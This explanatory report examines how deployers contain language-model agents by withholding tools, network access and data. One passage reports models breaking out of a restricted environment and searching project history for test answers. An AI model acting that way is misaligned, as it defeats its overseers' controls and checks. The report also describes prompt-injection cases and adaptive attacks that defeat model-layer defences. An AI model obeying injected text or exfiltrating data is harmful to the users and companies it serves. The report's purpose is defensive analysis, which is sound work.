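# Capability Stripping: Containing Commercial Language Models by Withholding Tools, Network Access and Data

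## What does it mean to contain a model by taking capabilities away?

Capability stripping means limiting the harm that a deployed AI model can do by withholding tools, network access or data from it. The software around the model enforces the limits, so they hold whatever the model tries to do. Engineers usually talk about least privilege, sandboxing or containment instead, and they restricted ordinary programs this way for decades before language models existed. The practice matters more now because companies sell models that take actions as well as write. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advised organisations never to give such systems broad or unrestricted access. AI safety researchers have a related idea called boxing, which means isolating an AI system so that it can affect the world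 only through channels its keepers choose.

### From text to action

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an assistant meant to tidy a user's files, and points out that the model has no access to the files or the operating system until a developer builds it. Without that access, a model asked to delete a folder can at most write a command for someone else to run.

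Developers supply the access through tools. A tool is a function outside the model that it can call, such as one that queries a database, runs a shell command or sends an email. The developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. To use one, the model writes a request with the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop like this to carry out a task in several steps. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, breaks the loop into planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the agent's state. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

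Capability stripping takes effect in the software that reads a model's requests. To delete a file, the model has to write a request for a program to carry out. If the program has no function for deleting files, the request has no effect. Dehghantanha therefore treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other software must check before it runs.

A model without tools can still do harm through its words, by misleading a reader or embarrassing the company that deployed it. It can also still have a network connection if its chat window loads images automatically, as some do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list this as a way for a chatbot to leak customer data. The model writes an image address that contains the data, and the window sends the data out when it fetches the image.

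### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, splits the risk of an agent into two parts: how likely a failure is, and how much damage it could do. Security practitioners commonly call the second part the blast radius, the most damage a system could do if it misbehaved or were compromised. As a rough guide, expected harm is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the damage it causes. If an agent handles 100,000 emails and goes wrong on one in 10,000, it fails ten times, and its access determines whether those failures are ten odd replies or ten leaked customer files.

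Model-layer defences aim to reduce the likelihood that an attack succeeds. They include safety training, written instructions to the model, and classifiers (smaller models that look for signs of an attack or a dangerous action). Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers had 100 tries and could adapt between them. Newer models do better. Willison, a programmer who has tracked these attacks for years, describes a test from the summer of 2026 in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with an action-checking classifier switched on. Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger got malicious code past the same classifier by another method, with a success rate he put at 80%. Even a perfect score on such a test would measure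 only the likelihood of a successful attack, not what the attacker could then reach.

Environment-layer defences are restrictions that the surrounding software enforces, such as a database account that can read but not write. They limit how much damage an agent can do. In Anthropic's example, if passwords and access keys never enter the isolated environment where the agent works, nobody can extract them from it, whatever causes the failure. Protection that works regardless of the cause is valuable because agents fail for at least three different reasons.

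A user may be careless or malicious. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent has broad permission to install software updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The model may also misbehave without a bad instruction. Anthropic has seen its models break out of a restricted environment to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers expect more capable models to make fewer plain errors but find more routes around restrictions that nobody wrote down. Finally, an outsider may attack the agent, either by conventional hacking or by writing something for the model to read.

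### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of recruitment software that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

The weakness comes from how a model reads text. An application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside document into one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Engineers fixed that flaw with queries that keep commands and data apart. A language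 model has no such separation, and David C thinks it may never have one.

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" and discusses it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules. A jailbreak tends to embarrass the vendor, whereas in the prompt injections that matter most for agents, a third party gets the agent to act against the person or company it works for.

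Early prompt injections were blunt commands planted in web pages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes attacks that now look more like scams. In one example from 2025, a plausible office email about restructuring documents assured the assistant that it had full authority to retrieve and submit an employee's details. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI concludes that a system should limit the effect of manipulation even when some of it succeeds, as a shop does with its human support staff. David C suggests measuring that effect as the worst that could happen if the attacker controlled the agent's tools directly.

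### What deployers withhold

Deployers can take away tools, network access or data. They withhold a tool by leaving it off the agent's list or by supplying a narrower version, such as one that can look up an order but not cancel it. They usually restrict network access by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, processes and addresses a program can reach. Egress control, a set of rules on which outside addresses the system may contact, often uses an allowlist, which permits the listed addresses and blocks all others. Deployers withhold data by keeping records and credentials out of the agent's reach, or by giving it access only to the records relevant to the current task.

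Tools, network access and data overlap. A tool that sends email is also a route to the outside network, and a general database tool amounts to access to everything in the database. Even a short list of tools can therefore give an agent broad access.

The rule behind all of this is least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. It comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey of how shared computers could keep their users' information apart, where it was one of eight design principles. Their main reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, and they compared it to the military rule of "need to know".

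Capability stripping is often used alongside safeguards that work differently. Safety training and classifiers belong to the model layer. An approval prompt, which asks a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it, leaves the capability in place and relies on the person's judgement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Their paper sorts defences into those in the model, those that rely on the user and those in the surrounding system, but the last group includes filters that use AI to spot attacks and can miss them. A stricter test is to suppose that the model tries its hardest to cause harm, every classifier misses it and every person approves every action. Capability stripping has prevented whatever the agent still cannot do.

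### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule of thumb for choosing what to withhold is Willison's lethal trifecta. The trifecta is the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. The attacker puts instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them and fetches private data. The agent then exfiltrates the data, meaning it sends the data somewhere the attacker can read it.

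Theft by this route requires untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them stops it. Without untrusted content, the attacker cannot give the agent instructions. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing, and one that cannot send data out can collect it but not deliver it to the attacker. The argument is appealing largely because it does not depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

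Containing a model by removing a capability assumes that the capability is really gone, and it is hard to list every route by which data can leave. Willison includes any web request, any image that loads from an outside address and any link that a user might click. He still thinks that these routes are usually the easiest part to restrict without ruining the product, and vendors who fixed data-leak flaws mostly did so by blocking the route out.

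### A support agent, one part at a time

A customer support agent for a furniture retailer might read incoming email, look up customer accounts and send replies, which gives it the whole trifecta. A stranger could send what looks like a complaint about a late sofa but also tells the agent to look up a different customer and include that person's address and orders in its reply. If the model complies, its reply delivers the stolen data to the stranger, and the company's records show an ordinary answered ticket.

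Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) works through a similar exercise for a personal email assistant, which can stay safe by writing only to trusted contacts. The retailer's problem is harder because its agent has to answer strangers, including the attacker.

Suppose the retailer removes the untrusted content, so that the agent no longer reads customers' emails and works only from summaries that employees type in. An outsider now has to deceive an employee, or plant text in something else the agent reads, such as a delivery note on an account. But the product loses nearly all its value, since the agent's job was to read the mail. A milder design from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs only the one that matches. A hostile message can then trigger only an approved request, but the agent also turns away every honest customer whose problem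 the developers did not foresee.

Removing the private data means cutting off the account lookup. The agent can still explain the returns policy or give the width of a bookcase, but it cannot tell customers where their orders are. An attacker can no longer steal customer records through it, but can still make it send false promises or a malicious link under the company's name. A partial cut keeps most of the agent's usefulness. If the company verifies who is writing, its software can limit the agent to that customer's account for the length of the conversation, so the stranger with the sofa complaint gets back only their own details. An attacker can still go after a customer's data by tricking that customer into pasting in a hostile message, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe.

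The last option is to stop the agent from sending replies. The agent reads the mail, looks up the account and leaves a note for an employee, who writes the answer. An attacker can still corrupt the note, perhaps by getting the agent to record that a refund is due, but the data stays inside the company as long as the screen that shows the note does not load outside images. Customers no longer get instant answers, and the retailer saves much less labour than it hoped. Many companies would have the agent draft the reply and let an employee press send. That recovers the time, but it replaces the barrier with an approval prompt, and an employee who sends drafts unread could send the data to the attacker.

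### Harm without theft

None of these cuts would stop an agent with a tool for cancelling orders from using it. The trifecta describes only data theft. Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), calls this the one problem with it, because a hijacked agent with tools can do other, nastier things. OpenAI, writing about its own browser agent, mentions sending money and deleting cloud files.

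A case from June 2026 closely resembles the retailer's situation. Meta had connected an AI support bot to Instagram's account recovery process, and hackers took over high-profile accounts by asking the bot to link them to a new email address. Willison doubted that this counted as prompt injection, because the attackers simply asked. They did the damage through a tool that could change who controlled an account, and didn't need to extract any private data from the bot.

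The wording of Meta's Rule of Two, published seven months earlier, covers this kind of harm. The rule widens the third part of the trifecta from communicating outward to "change state or communicate externally", and allows an agent at most two of the three properties in a session unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. But it still deals only with attackers who feed text to the model. One of Meta's examples, a coding agent that reads only trusted material and can alter live company systems, satisfies the rule but could still wreck those systems by mistake. This is why Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

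The furniture retailer therefore has to decide separately about each tool that changes something, whether or not the trifecta is present. If the agent must give refunds, the retailer can have the payment system enforce a maximum amount, as OpenAI describes for human support staff.

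## How common is it, and what do deployed systems go without?

Nobody keeps a register of deployed agents and their limits, so the furniture retailer could not look up what similar companies do. The evidence comes from developers who agreed to talk to researchers, companies' public documents, one model provider's usage logs, and settings files in public code repositories. Together, these sources allow a rough test of whether capability stripping is the default or just recommended.

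### What developers report about their own agents

The most detailed account comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, then kept the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so most of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

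These agents have little autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent runs for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent follows a workflow that developers set in advance. One insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides only how to carry out each of these tasks. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, in a sandbox and with automated tests of the result.

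Agents run for more steps when the count includes prototypes and research systems. Pan and colleagues think this is because teams deliberately cut autonomy for production, but less ambitious projects may also be more likely to reach customers.

A step limit controls how long an agent works unsupervised, not what it can reach, so it is not really capability stripping. An agent with a tool for deleting records can delete them in one step. A fixed workflow can restrict more, since the software can offer the model only the tools for the current stage. But the interviewed teams also set bounds through prompting, which is only a model-layer defence.

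Fewer teams described limits that hold regardless of what the model does. Six keep their agents read-only. One of these agents diagnoses outages, files a bug report and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. Three teams run the agent in a sandbox or a simulated copy of the real system. A code migration agent, for instance, makes and tests its changes in a copy, and the code moves to the real system only after it passes checks. One team built simplified wrappers around its production tools, and the agent can call only the wrappers. Another gives the agent the same permissions as its user, but said that agents could get around this when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

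At most eleven of the 20 teams mentioned using any of these approaches. Some of the others may have had limits that did not come up, since a restricted database account is easy to forget in an hour's conversation. None of the four approaches is specifically a limit on network access, although a sandbox often includes one.

These deployers withhold data least. Of the 29 respondents who described their agent's data sources, 20 (69%) said that it retrieves confidential or sensitive information, while only about a third said that it retrieves lasting public data. Nineteen (about two thirds) said that it takes in live input from users, so at least ten of the 29 agents must combine confidential data with live user input. This combination gives an agent two parts of the lethal trifecta if its users are strangers, but 52% of the deployed agents mainly serve the company's own employees.

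The 69% figure includes any agent that retrieves confidential data, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that can open one patient's file from one that can search the whole hospital's records. The interviews suggest that some teams treat privacy as a legal matter. One healthcare team relied on contracts that stop its model provider from training on patient data, but those contracts don't limit what the agent itself could leak.

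In the interviews, teams put the quality of the agent's output ahead of security. They expected the design to provide security, because an agent that cannot write to a live system cannot do it much damage. The survey's support for that ranking is weaker than it looks. Some 38% of respondents named "core technical performance" as their hardest challenge, but security was not a separate option. The researchers had grouped defence against attacks with connecting to older systems, and privacy with user trust. Still, if teams restrict agents mainly to make them reliable, that would help explain why they limit writing more than reading. A mistaken write causes visible trouble for the product, whereas broad read access causes none until somebody abuses it.

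All of these counts come from a skewed sample. The researchers recruited through professional networks and events for people who build agents, companies chose whether to take part, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Every system had reached at least a pilot, so the study leaves out those that failed earlier. The numbers of teams are also small. Even in a random sample, six read-only teams out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of prevalence. The step counts are probably the most outdated figures, because models can now work alone for much longer than they could in 2025.

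### Making agents less agentic

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team, and had each one draw a bow-tie diagram of a risk that the team had tried to mitigate. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The developer then adds the controls meant to stop the causes and soften the consequences.

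The table shows how many developers described each main control, with an example. The last column gives an assessment of whether the control would still work if the model tried its hardest to cause harm.

| Control | Developers (of 35) | Example | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit adaptability | 15 | A predefined workflow replaces the agent's own choice of steps | Yes, if code fixes the steps |
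| Validate actions | 14 | A second model checks the agent's work | Not reliably |
| Sanitise data | 11 | Dummy data replaces personal details | Yes, for details that never reach the agent |
| Control access | 9 | The agent gets only its user's permissions | Yes, if software outside the model checks them |
| Limit tools | 8 | Each tool has one narrow purpose | Yes, for anything that no tool can do |
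| Limit autonomy | 7 | A user confirms before a deletion | Only if the user refuses |
| Narrow the goal | 5 | The agent gets an easier problem | No |

The counts show which controls developers turn to first. They don't measure how many products have each control, because each diagram covered a single risk. Nine developers mentioned access control, but the other 26 products may also have it, since a developer whose diagram was about inaccurate answers had little reason to mention it.

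Predictability seems to matter most to these developers. One replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow, and others hard-coded some recommendations or restricted the format of answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that companies make their products more agentic, run into new risks, and then manage them by making the products less agentic again. Many of the developers also gave commercial reasons for leaving controls out.

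A few of the controls closely follow the logic of the trifecta. One developer had an agent with access to both a confidential sales database and Google Search, and set it up never to use the two together. Other limits were only instructions to the model. One developer said "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints", because the agent could break them. About half of the 35 worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves ran on language models.

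IBM had an AI ethics board and its own governance tools at the time, and the researchers recruited people who had already worked on agent risks, so developers elsewhere may well do less.

### What vendors document

Developers' accounts mostly cover agents that a company built for a particular job. General-purpose products look different. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, as of the end of 2025. Nine had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, mainly coding tools and browser agents. Eight, typically consumer products, limited what the agent's tools could do. The review found no safeguards against harmful actions for another nine.

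Customers usually decide how to contain the agents they build on business platforms. The companies behind seven of the 13 such platforms in the index described optional guardrails but no sandboxing or other containment. The furniture retailer would probably buy such a platform and have to choose most of the limits itself. Some platforms narrow the choice. HubSpot's agents work mainly with a company's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox, and the agents' actions need approval unless the customer changes that setting.

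A product may have safeguards that its vendor has not documented. The researchers did not test the products, and only four of the companies sent substantive comments when invited to correct their entries. A vendor might also keep its defences secret for security reasons, though there is little obvious reason to hide a sandbox, which is an easy selling point.

The index also cannot show how common read-only agents are, because it included only products that could change things on a computer and choose their own tools. This explains some of the contrast with the interviews, since Pan and colleagues found agents that companies had narrowed to fit a business process, while Staufer and colleagues selected products for their breadth.

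### What the usage logs show

Usage logs don't depend on what people choose to report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models. For privacy reasons, Claude rather than people labelled the calls. It judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

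The 80% figure combines restricted permissions and human approval, so an agent with every tool available would count as safeguarded if a person approved its actions. The figure for human involvement is also too high. Anthropic checked the labels and found that Claude had sometimes marked a person as involved when none was.

The logs could overstate human supervision but undercount capability stripping. Claude could see the conversation around each tool call, but limits in the surrounding software, such as a firewall or a read-only database account, may leave no trace there.

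The small share of irreversible actions is better evidence of how agents behave than of what they can access. An agent that could wipe a database but never does will look harmless in a log. Anthropic also sampled individual calls, so a coding session with hundreds of small edits counts far more than a support agent that looks up one order. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.

Human involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest to 67% on the most complex. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but newer users switched approval off completely in about a fifth of their sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, so they were still watching it.

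### Settings in public code

The settings of coding agents are another kind of record, since programmers often store them alongside the code. Many projects now run agents through GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated tasks in response to events in a repository. A stranger's bug report can be such an event, so these agents are a good test of how people handle untrusted content.

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched about 197,000 active repositories in October 2026 and found 9,265 current workflows involving a coding agent. Of the workflows in which an issue or comment can start the agent, 85% restrict who may start it. This restriction helps, but a trusted maintainer can still start an agent that then reads a stranger's text. Only 19% of these workflows specify permissions for the agent's access token, the credential that determines what a workflow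 can change in the repository. The rest get the repository's default permissions, which may be narrow or broad.

The same study has one of the few figures on network access. Of 1,120 files written for GitHub's own agent workflow system, 50.8% set a custom network policy and 2.7% explicitly configured a sandbox. A custom policy can add permitted addresses, so some of the 50.8% may have loosened their network rules. Files that didn't configure a sandbox may still have run in one. Ogenrwot and colleagues recorded what the files declare and did not observe the agents running.

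It is equally rare for public coding-agent setups to do the opposite and approve a broad class of commands in advance, such as any Python program. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,660 setups and found such settings in 2.5% of them, or 12.6% of those with the kinds of file where the grants would appear. Skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular task, can also approve tools, and 3.8% of setups had one that did so broadly. Neither count includes permissions that developers grant privately on their own machines.

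So most projects leave the agent's permissions at the defaults rather than publicly tightening them or granting full access. This gives the companies that make coding agents a large influence over how much access is normal.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports an even lower rate of explicit limits. Fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files declared permission boundaries, compared with 33% of ordinary GitHub Actions workflows. The comparison is shaky because it rests on 31 confirmed cases from a tool that Madatha calls fragile, some of the file formats have no place to put permissions, and the paper proposes a product to fill the gap.

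Written warnings do not make up for the missing settings either. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) found safety instructions of any kind in 25.0% of 288 files for GitHub's agent system. Only 9.4% addressed prompt injection.

### Which restrictions are normal

Narrow tasks and human supervision are the norm in both the survey and the usage logs, even after allowing for the generous labelling in the logs. Most deployed agents therefore do much less than their models could. But a narrow task reliably limits an agent only if the agent also lacks the tools to do anything else.

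Hard limits are common but not standard. Companies often withhold write access from agents they add to an existing business process, where an employee would act on the result anyway. Products sold on their ability to complete tasks cannot give up write access so easily. Vendors document sandboxes mainly for agents that write code or operate a browser, and much less for business platforms.

Network access is the hardest to judge, because the interviews barely cover it and the best figure comes from a single coding system. Data is the clearest exception to least privilege, at least in its simplest form, keeping sensitive records away from the agent. It is unknown how often companies give an agent one customer's record instead of the whole database. For the retailer's customers, how much of the database the agent can see matters more than whether it handles confidential data.

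## Why restrict the system instead of making the model robust?

Deployers restrict the system mainly because they do not control the model, its defences sometimes fail, and some attacks look just like legitimate work. The furniture retailer could instead leave its agent's access broad and rely on a model that is hard to fool. If that worked, the agent would be more useful, and nobody would have to decide which tools and records to withhold.

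### Renting the model

Most companies that deploy agents rent a model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. They cannot change its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed use an off-the-shelf model. They can write instructions for it, add a filter or switch providers, but they cannot train it to resist attacks on their own business.

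Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the result works only for that version of the model. When the provider retires the version, the customer has to train and test again, whereas a read-only database account can stay as it is.

An upgrade can also make robustness worse. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. A customer who chooses a robust model also may not always get it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1 describes classifiers that pass some cyber security requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one coding test, the classifiers passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack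 came through the older model. Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests it answered itself.

Deployers rent the model, so they cannot fix it themselves, but they could wait for the provider to fix it. Anthropic can train its own models however it likes, yet its engineers still put most of their effort at limiting damage into the environment around the model. There must be a reason to restrict the system that applies even to a company that owns its model.

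### What retries do to a low failure rate

Attackers can try repeatedly, and a stranger can send the retailer's agent 1,000 emails at almost no cost. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 10% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reported that when the security company Promptfoo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could spread the attempt over several turns of conversation. But some tasks may resist every attack, and retrying those does not help the attacker.

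The second effect may explain why attackers' success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from about 0.1% on one attempt to only 5–6% after 100, when the formula predicts nearly 10%. Suppose that 94 tasks in 100 are immune and that each attempt on the other six has a 1 in 60 chance of success. The average success rate is then 0.1% for one attempt and about 5% after 100. If the real pattern is similar, a deployer's risk depends mostly on whether its own task is one of the vulnerable ones.

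Fable 5.1 did better on an updated benchmark of fixed attacks from the security company Gray Swan. Five of 7,124 test runs succeeded (0.07%), and the chance of at least one success was 0.7% over ten attempts and 1.0% over 15. This time the figures almost exactly match the formula, though five successes are too few to show much. After 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% for tasks in which the model operated a graphical screen and 0.0% for tasks in which it called tools, as the retailer's agent would. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

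Attackers who could refine their methods did much better in some settings. The table shows Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, including requests that an older model answered. The extra safeguards are probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it, and a classifier that also checks the agent's actions during browsing.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success without extra safeguards | Success with extra safeguards |
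|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |

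The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios, and differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. A success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model. A filter that blocks most attempts gives little protection against an attacker who can make 200. Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36.

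Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked. A real attacker would not know the retailer's set-up in such detail, and repeated failures might reveal the attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for that reason. But an attacker can rent the same model and practise on a rough copy of the retailer's agent, where failures would not appear in the retailer's logs. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can also send one email to each of 1,000 retailers.

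OpenAI's figures come from different tests, so they can't be used for a ranking. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, where the attack arrives in outside content. If each indirect injection independently had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

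### Attacks with nothing to detect

Making a model more robust helps only if an attack contains something the model can detect. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee and tricked them into pasting prepared instructions into Claude Code. The instructions looked like routine work, but following them sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs.

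Anthropic's model-layer defences rely heavily on what the user wants. Here the user had typed the instructions, so a classifier looking for instructions from an outsider had nothing unusual to find. Anthropic's engineers think a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. They conclude that only controls on the environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them.

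All 25 runs used the same prompt, so 24 out of 25 is the success rate of one well-made attack, not of such attacks in general. The phrase "only the environment" may also be too strong, since a more suspicious model could have asked why credentials needed to leave the machine. But programmers often send credentials to outside services when setting up software, and a model that questioned every such step would get in the way of honest work. A list of permitted addresses blocks the theft without anyone guessing the employee's motives.

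The retailer has the same weakness if its employees can use the agent. If a caller persuades an employee to look up "my sister's order", the model receives a request that looks proper.

### Published defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) is the most thorough test of model-layer defences. The researchers, several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates, but their tests used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose search methods that took no account of the defence.

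Nasr and colleagues instead wrote attacks for each defence. Their automated methods repeatedly propose attacks, score them and revise the best ones. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand. The table shows results against prompt injection defences.

| Type of defence | How it works | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the outside content | Above 95% for two defences, up from as low as 1% on fixed attacks |
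| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% for one defence, up from 2% on fixed attacks |
| Filtering | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Above 90% for three classifiers, 71% for a fourth |
| Secret check | Runs the model a second time on a dummy task and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The training-based defences matter most to the argument about renting, because they show what a deployer might gain from controlling the weights. Against an adaptive attacker, that gain was close to nothing. The classifiers failed because many successful attacks read like ordinary office policy, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text. The reason was similar in Anthropic's exercise.

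People still did better than the automated methods. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and in the classifier tests the attacking program could see the classifier's confidence. The underlying models are now old. Nasr and colleagues also think classifiers are worth having because they stop careless or opportunistic attackers. The more lasting result is that attack tests can prove a defence breakable but cannot prove it secure, since a better attacker may succeed where others failed. All 12 defences left the agent's tools and data in place, so the study did not directly test how well capability stripping works.

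Later results support the warning about fixed tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Claude Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark in July 2026. By September, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its latest models score too well on the common robustness tests for the tests to distinguish between them, and OpenAI has trained an automated attacker to find the remaining weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security vendor with a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but Anthropic's own results with the stronger coding attacker are consistent with its findings.

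### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both addressed this question in December 2025. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". To find attacks before criminals do, OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model can rehearse in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning after each attempt. One attack it found was an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that work, and expects this to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

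David C, writing for the Centre, is more pessimistic about training. In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can normally fix such a program, but David C thinks no such fix exists for a language model, and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". David C therefore advises designers to limit the model's actions with ordinary code around it, and to consider not using a language model at all where they cannot accept the remaining risk. David C also endorses the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule the retailer's agent, while reading a stranger's email, could do only what the stranger is entitled to do.

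Neither position proves that a solution is impossible. David C's argument concerns current language models, and a future design might separate instructions from data. "Never fully solved" is also a fairly weak claim, since engineers never remove every flaw from ordinary software either. In practice, a deployer has to judge whether attacks have become rare enough, given what the agent can access.

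Browser agents seem more robust to attack than they did in 2025. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. But 1,100 failed attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.3%. Anthropic's testers had also developed the attacks on Fable 5.1 against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 would resist attacks made for it.

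### The case for relying on the model

Models have quickly become more robust to prompt injection. On one version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On the harder version, it fell from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic lists prompt injection as Opus 5's largest improvement in agent safety. The retailer lets its employees open customer accounts even though they sometimes fall for scams. If a model is harder to deceive than they are, it seems odd to deny it the same access. Restrictions also make the agent less useful every day, even though attacks are only occasional.

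This argument works well for agents that can do only modest damage. It is weaker for agents with broad access, because the comparison with employees leaves out scale. A trick that fools one employee may fail on the next, but one that fools a model can quickly be used against every company that uses that model. Better models also help attackers. OpenAI expects its automated attacker to improve as the underlying models do, and criminals can use capable models too.

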